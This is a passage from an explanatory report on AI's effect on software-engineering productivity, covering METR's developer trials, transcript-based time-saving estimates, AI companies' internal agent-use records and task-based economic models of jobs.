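METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each, and had strict quality standards. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

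Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

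METR fixed the list of tasks before randomization, which affected the result. Earlier researchers had often counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, but counting lines would have shown a large gain even though developers were slower with AI.

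Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9% of the time and waiting took 4%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

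Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The slowdown was larger on the tasks that developers knew best. They warned against generalising from this setting, and said that their results were consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

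Sixteen people are also a small sample for a general claim. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated what repeated trials might show if the effect of AI varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Even without any progress in AI, the results could plausibly range from developers taking 55% less time with AI to taking almost three times as long. The reanalysis estimated a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed people down on average.

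### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider mix of projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published the results on 24 February 2026.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
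|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Cutting task time by 18% means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both intervals for the second trial include no change, and METR considers the data unreliable evidence of how AI now affects developers' speed, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing.

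A growing share of developers stayed out of the trial because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and 1.8 with it, and two more that take twenty hours each without AI and two with it. If the developer submits only the first eight, METR measures a saving of 10%. Across all ten, AI would cut the work from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of two thirds. The real bias is probably much smaller, because METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out, but the missing ones are those that AI helps most.

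Other problems made the estimate harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which probably drove some developers away too. Some were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers also worked on another task while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long either had taken.

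METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. In its progress report for the same period, METR makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration". METR bases its argument for a speed-up less on the measured times than on its conversations with participants and its reasoning about who dropped out.

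That reasoning has a weak point, because developers who refuse to work without AI clearly value it, but the developers in the 2025 trial valued it too, even though it slowed them down. Some of them told METR that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to like a tool even if it saves no time. However, the 2025 trial was also missing some tasks. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a post on LessWrong, describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The original 19% may therefore also overstate the slowdown somewhat. The developer found a slowdown believable in early 2025, but much less so with the models released a few months later.

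### Other trials, measured differently

Most other trials found gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial in which programmers had to write a basic web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, finished 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this is a standard exercise and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

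In 2024, Elise Paradis and colleagues at Google gave 96 of the company's engineers a more realistic assignment. The engineers with AI were about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. Every engineer did the same assignment, which makes the two groups easier to compare, but none of them worked on code they had maintained for years.

The largest trial, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* by Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that gave a random subset of 4,867 developers access to Copilot. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of about 10 points. The developers were doing their normal jobs, but pull requests vary in size, and a developer can split one large change into two.

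A simple average of these results would mean little, because the first two concern time on a set exercise and the third concerns the number of changes. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that studies can usually be compared only on the direction of an effect. Most of the process measures it catalogued concern time, and as many of those rely on participants' perceptions as on objective measurement. METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to doubt perceived times.

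Newer experiments with agents also measure performance after the first task. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who worked with coding agents did better on the initial task, but they understood the code less well and were no better at extending it. They still preferred the agents. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a similar result from a randomised trial with 52 developers. AI lowered their scores on a comprehension test, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. A trial that only measures the time to a first working version misses this loss. The loss also matters for step 3, because someone who does not understand the code will probably miss more of an agent's mistakes.

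METR's latest design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants had no reason to drop out and couldn't choose an easier task. But the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next and doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. The task is also of the kind at which models improve fastest, because a script's running time is easy to measure.

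### Why a longer horizon need not mean a large uplift

When METR measured a slowdown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. Both findings can be true because people spend time describing tasks to the agent and checking its work. Under the delegation model with a perfect check, a two-hour task that takes 15 minutes to describe and 30 minutes to check is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds more than 37.5% of the time.

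METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 38% of slightly shorter open-source tasks and that repairs took 26 minutes. With those figures, the developer would finish roughly nine minutes late. The developers in the trial mostly worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole tasks, so this does not explain the 19% slowdown measured there. It does show how a capable agent can fail to save time.

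Delegation becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer, because fifteen minutes spent describing a task hardly matters when the task takes two days. In the 2025 trial, METR asked developers to submit tasks of at most two hours or to split longer ones. That limit made sense for the models of the time, but with agents that can finish a week's work, it would exclude the tasks on which delegation saves the most time.

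Familiarity with the code widens the gap further. METR times its benchmark tasks with people who are new to the code, while the developers in the 2025 trial had made an average of 1,500 changes to theirs. An agent that matches a newcomer may be of little help to these developers but could save a recent hire a lot of time. The average uplift therefore depends heavily on who took part. In METR's second trial, returning developers gained more than newly recruited ones, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to draw a conclusion from the difference.

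### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Because fewer people are willing to work without AI, METR has also tried to estimate uplift without a control group. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. An AI model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. Deng divided that estimate by the time the person had spent and got a time saving of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

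Deng measured the time spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing adds little or nothing to the count, so the method probably misses some of the time spent checking code. The model's estimates of how long the work would take without AI are rough too. Deng compared 34 of them with people's estimates. The two typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the model's were usually longer. When several staff members estimated their own savings, every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts.

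The person with the highest saving ran at least 2.3 agents at once on average, while the other six ran between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng thinks running several agents may explain part of the difference in savings, and that METR's trials, which gave developers one task at a time, could miss this gain.

Transcripts also leave out everything people do without an agent. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours, four times as fast as before, and spends the other four in meetings. The day's output is 2.5 times what it would have been, not four times. This assumes that all the extra coding is worth doing. If the researcher used to code for four hours a day and needs no more code than before, the same work takes five hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.6 times.

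Deng regards the transcript figures as a soft upper bound on real uplift, and METR regards the trial figures as a lower bound. The true value may well be between them, but the range is very wide, and the two estimates come from different people.

### Faster at which work?

Deng's method also counts work that nobody would have done by hand. In one staff member's transcripts, which included eight pull requests that a person had timed, almost half of the estimated hours were for work the staff member would not have done without AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work.

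A hypothetical example shows how far these can differ. Without AI, a developer fixes four bugs a day, spending two hours on each. With AI, a fix takes an hour and a half, and a dashboard takes one hour instead of ten. The developer now fixes four bugs and builds two dashboards a day, and each dashboard is worth as much to the company as one fix.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours of fixes now take 6 | 1.3 times |
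| New tasks | 28 hours of work by hand now take 8 | 3.5 times |
| Value | 6 units of value a day instead of 4 | 1.5 times |

An employer deciding how many engineers to keep needs the value figure, or the figure for old tasks if the company needs no more software than before, though developers are more likely to notice the 3.5 figure.

The same gap appears in METR's survey of 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, conducted between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR also examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more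 questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Work started and work finished

In all these experiments a person gave the instructions and decided when the result was good enough, so none of them tests whether a company could remove the person.

Trials of individual developers also don't measure what happens when all their colleagues speed up at once. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Because the companies weren't randomly assigned, the comparison assumes that all would otherwise have developed in the same way. After companies adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks rose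 only slightly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that tasks had simply become larger.

The extra code was delayed in review. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. One developer with an agent can pass the additional checking to colleagues who have time for it, but nobody has that time when everyone has an agent.

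A randomised trial outside software has a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes giving two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so a gain in papers may still come. Researchers who had adopted agents on their own did produce more than those who hadn't, a comparison that would have misled Anthropic without the random assignment.

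Companies can respond to a review bottleneck by hiring more reviewers, accepting less careful reviews, or having another agent review the code. Hiring reviewers would increase the number of engineers they employ, while automating review would reduce it. A trial that gives one developer a new tool and leaves the rest of the team unchanged can't show which option companies will choose.

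## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

The companies that build coding agents are among their heaviest users, and in 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published records of that use. The records cover ordinary work that people chose to delegate, so they are not affected by the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. But they have no control group, and the companies, which all sell the agents, decide what to publish. The records bear on step 2, whether agents succeed at real work as often as on benchmark tasks of the same length, and on step 3, whether a company can let them do that work unsupervised.

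### Agent hours and human hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company's research organisation uses agents. OpenAI counts everyone there as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the figures cover software engineering as well as science. Until June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

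OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. The median researcher used \$2,400 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, up from about \$600 in mid-August.

OpenAI's August ratio counts agents' running time, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science. Six hours spent on a hopeless approach add as much to the total as six hours spent fixing an important bug. Running time can also understate the work, because an agent often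 does in one hour what takes a person several.

OpenAI also asked 101 people, hypothetically, what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents produce about as much as ten without, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. This is weak evidence that a company needs fewer engineers for the same output, because people in METR's trials were poor judges of how much AI helped them.

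### What researchers hand over

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, design, building, running, analysis, and communicating the results. In January, most of the output was code for experiments and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

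That share probably understates the use of agents for planning, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, or fragments of text, and a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. The share also depends on what people chose to delegate, and they may keep decisions that an agent could make. But OpenAI reports separately that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

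Technical help is the clearest case of agents taking over work that engineers did for each other. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that its members could improve other systems.

Agents were much less successful at some kinds of work than at others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Task length may explain part of the difference, but inference and serving code is production software that has to be fast and reliable, and writing it is closer to most engineers' jobs than monitoring a training run is.

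### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's November figures give the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without a person correcting, redirecting or completing the work.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to the September post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. If that was also true in March, when agents finished 13% of such tasks alone, they succeeded on more than 26% with or without help.

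For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort past sessions into successes and failures. OpenAI grouped the sessions by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the reported success rate misleading. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are uncertain, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The uncertain tasks probably include much of the work that calls for judgement, since its results are hard to check. If so, OpenAI's data lean towards checkable work, as METR's suite does.

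OpenAI's classifier can also be wrong about the outcomes it does record. The automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted two to three times as much work as people did, and OpenAI's classifier may or may not be more accurate. The times people would need for the tasks are also estimates. In METR's transcript study, a model's estimates of task times typically differed from people's by a factor of two or three, and were usually higher. An overestimate of that size would put a two-hour task in the four-to-eight-hour group.

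Finally, the number of interventions doesn't show how much work they took. In the delegation model, an engineer spends half an hour describing the task and an hour checking the result. If the engineer also stepped in twice, for 15 minutes each time, the total would still be only two hours for a six-hour task.

### Naam's comparison

Naam compared data of this kind with the horizons that benchmarks imply. Google had published comparable data with its model Gemini 4 Argon. When Naam matched each company's models to benchmark scores, the benchmark horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Another version of the comparison used the best model available from any company on 1 September and gave a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

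Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Researchers there could expect an agent to succeed 80% of the time only on jobs that would take a person about ten minutes or less.

A rough check is to fit METR's formula to OpenAI's October success rates, placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, and a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours.

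The same calculation for March gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. Over seven months the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, and the 80% figures support this. At 50% success, agents are improving more slowly on OpenAI's own work than on benchmarks, where the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but the difference is not dramatic. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizon lies far outside their range, so it is less reliable than the 50% horizon.

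### How much of the gap survives

Naam's post discusses the objections about the benchmark index and impossible requests, and a third objection that Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies that published data.

Anthropic's possible lead could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with internal results from two companies. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which Naam calculated by comparing each company's models with their own scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much higher success, 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. But that figure can't be compared with OpenAI's, because a Claude model judged the sessions and Anthropic grouped them by how open-ended they were, not by how long the work would take a person.

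Impossible requests cap any agent's success rate, as broken benchmark tasks do, so an 80% horizon can exist only if no more than about a fifth of requests are impossible. Removing that many impossible requests from OpenAI's October figures and refitting the curve raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, a large correction but far less than thirtyfold. An employer would also not want to remove all of these cases, because finding out that a request is impossible and telling the person who made it is part of an engineer's job.

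The reconstructed benchmark figures are a more serious weakness. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from general benchmark scores, and METR never measured an 80% horizon of that length. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 implies a 50% horizon of about 24 hours on 1 September. The 80% horizons in METR's data have mostly been between a tenth and a fifth of the 50% horizons, which would put this one at about two and a half to five hours. On that basis, the benchmark horizon was 12 to 24 times OpenAI's, rather than 133 times.

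Much of the remaining gap may exist because METR and OpenAI count different people's time. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small experiment. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's systems, this difference alone could explain most of a 12-to-24-fold gap, and agents would be about as good as METR's figures imply.

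Changes in what people delegate affect the growth rate. Suppose agents complete 40% of easier three-hour tasks and 10% of harder ones in March, and 60% and 30% in October. If harder tasks grow from 20% to 80% of requests over that time, the overall success rate rises only from 34% to 36%, although agents have improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds. People may instead have learned which tasks not to give agents, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, and that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise.

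The internal figures are also too high as a measure of the whole job, because people rarely give an agent tasks they expect it to fail. The success rate on all of a researcher's two-to-four-hour tasks is therefore probably below 46%.

The evidence therefore supports the direction of Naam's gap better than its size. Closing a 12-to-24-fold gap would take 13 to 17 months at the benchmark's doubling time, or 18 to 23 months at the five-month doubling time of OpenAI's 50% horizon. It would take much longer if the 80% horizon really has stalled.

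### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success on single tasks does not show how much AI speeds up a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

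METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9.

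The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up never happened. The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only released models, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

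METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR could not observe Anthropic working without Claude, and it stresses how uncertain the estimate is. Globaia reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

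Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions, and it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The agreement is some reassurance about the estimate, though both used Anthropic's data.

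AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. AP left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, on which AI improves fastest. Doubling the rate of progress also does not mean that Anthropic could match its old rate with half its engineers.

### Faster research under human direction

According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speed-up came mainly from AI that helps researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

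Those findings are compatible with a doubling of pace. Suppose a team spends 20 working days improving a model: four deciding what to try and judging the results, and 16 writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. If agents cut the 16 days to six, the team finishes in ten days, twice as fast. People still make every decision, and deciding and judging now take 40% of the team's time instead of 20%.

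As Anthropic's engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, the same problem that Chen and Stratton found at other companies. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it enters the code base. This takes some work off the reviewers, but in a retrospective test, such checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

People may also lose the job of directing the work. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It judged the model's idea better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

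Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The test also covers only the next step within a project, not the larger decision of which projects to start. Still, the rise from 51% to 64% in five months is evidence that models are getting better at this kind of judgement.

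OpenAI's researchers also gave a mixed account, according to The Rundown AI. They complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement, and said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

### What a share of code measures

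Executives often summarise this work by saying that AI writes most of their company's code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more.

The 80% is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude, while the leaders' figure includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's code and ordinary programs automatically generated some of the remaining lines.

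Another of Anthropic's figures supports this. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers had typed the other 20% themselves, each would have been writing up to 1.6 times as much code by hand as before they had agents. It is much more likely that they type very little and that the 80% understates Claude's share.

Even if agents wrote all the code, engineers might save only a modest amount of time, because they would still have to describe the work and read the results, and writing code was only part of their week.

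The amount of code can also grow faster than its value. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

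Some of the extra code comes from valuable work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it takes no tasks away from engineers. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

Lines of code can also understate agents' work, because finding a fault may take days of skilled work and change only a line or two. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, a search that would normally take two to three days.

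Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research and development AI carries out, weighted by the time the tasks take people. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company listed about 15,000 tasks from its records for July, and Claude models researched and rated how far AI had automated each one.

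By August, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work by this measure. It led 26%, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The 26% is a much better guide to an engineer's job than the 80% share of code, although Claude supplied the ratings.

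## From tasks to an occupation: what economic theory says

Anthropic's index divides research and development into tasks. Economists have divided jobs in much the same way for more than twenty years, because a new technology usually takes over some activities in a job but not others. Their models are relevant to steps 4 to 6 of the argument, which go from single tasks to the number of engineers that companies employ.

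### A job as a bundle of tasks

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane popularised this approach in 2003. According to *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), they found that American work shifted from routine tasks towards analysis and dealing with people between 1960 and 1998, and that nearly all of the shift took place within occupations, so many jobs kept their titles while their tasks changed.

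*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three ways technology can change demand for labour. When machines take over some tasks, employers need less labour for those tasks (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more and employers may need more people for the remaining tasks. Innovation can create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

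If an agent starts writing a team's tests, engineers no longer spend hours writing them. But the company can now afford a feature it would have dropped, and somebody has to check that the tests cover the right cases. This added work may not equal the work removed. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

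Software engineers seem to be taking on the new task of directing AI, judging its output and correcting it. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) propose calling this "supervisory engineering work". They surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. They asked only whether people spent more or less time on each activity, so we can't tell from their results whether supervision fills the hours that coding used to take.

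A task in these models is a kind of activity, such as reviewing code, whereas a task in METR's suite is a single piece of work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a time horizon measures how long one piece of work takes, not what share of the working week that kind of work fills. An engineer who reviews six changes a day at ten minutes each spends an hour a day on reviews. A database migration that takes two weeks but comes up every two years fills about 2% of the engineer's time. An agent whose horizon grows from a day to two weeks might become able to do the migration without getting any better at the reviews.

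### What an exposure score measures

Many predictions about occupations start from an exposure score. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), the method became famous for finding that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had at least half.

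If AI made every one of an engineer's tasks exactly twice as fast, the job would be 100% exposed but would still take half the hours. Yet when people hear that a job is 80% exposed, they imagine 80% of it disappearing, as the economist Alex Imas observes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

AI use also lags behind exposure. In its study of AI's labour market impacts, Anthropic estimated that 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations are exposed to AI, but found enough work-related use of Claude to cover only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. Anthropic gave automated use full weight and use that assists a person half weight. True coverage is probably higher, because Anthropic can see only its own customers' use.

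Counting tasks instead of hours also distorts the scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that 44% of a massage therapist's tasks were exposed, but that these took only 16% of the working time. For actuaries, 37% of tasks were exposed, but these took 89% of the time. When they ranked occupations by exposed time, computer programmers entered the 25 most exposed, while web administrators and information security engineers dropped out because they spend much of their week planning and working with colleagues. Technical jobs that seem similar can therefore differ greatly in exposure.

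The scores also depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues describe a replication by Yin and others, who applied the 2023 rubric with three recent models as raters. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, which disagreed most about supervisory roles and jobs that combine mental and physical work. Many people expect engineers to be left with supervision, so the scores are least reliable for the work that matters most to this debate. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis would be largely invalid if a list of tasks does not capture how people do a job.

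### How engineers spend the week

The obvious starting point is the share of the week that engineers spend writing code, but estimates vary widely. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024. Atlassian (2025), which sells software to development teams, gives a figure from its own research on developers. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports estimates from 21 developers in a field study.

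| Source | Writing code | Other large items |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 11% | meetings 12%, debugging 9%, design 6%, code review 5% |
| Atlassian | 16% | |
| *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* | 29% | meetings 17%, debugging 14%, running tests 10% |

Much of the difference comes from what counts as coding. Kumar and colleagues asked developers about sixteen activities, and listed refactoring, writing tests and setting up the development environment separately from coding new features. In the smallest study, coding, debugging and running tests together take up 53% of the week. At Microsoft, coding and debugging together take up about 20%.

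All the figures are people's own estimates. Only 8% of the Microsoft developers who received the survey completed it, and the company was running a security drive at the time.

Estimates of time spent on code review vary too. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), the median among 100 respondents was about three hours a week, or 7.5% of a 40-hour week. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites 10–15% for large organisations.

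Two parts of the job that matter for replacement hardly appear in these numbers. The sixteen activities at Microsoft don't include working out what customers need, so that time must be counted under meetings, design and task management. Time spent on incidents, when a live system fails and someone has to repair it, is presumably split among debugging, monitoring and customer support tickets.

### The bottleneck formula

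Suppose AI speeds up a share $s$ of the work by a factor of $k$, and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the faster part now takes $s/k$ and the rest takes $1-s$, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. The table applies his argument to the coding-time shares above, to the 53% that includes debugging and running tests, and to two larger round numbers.

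| Share of the work sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Almost free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
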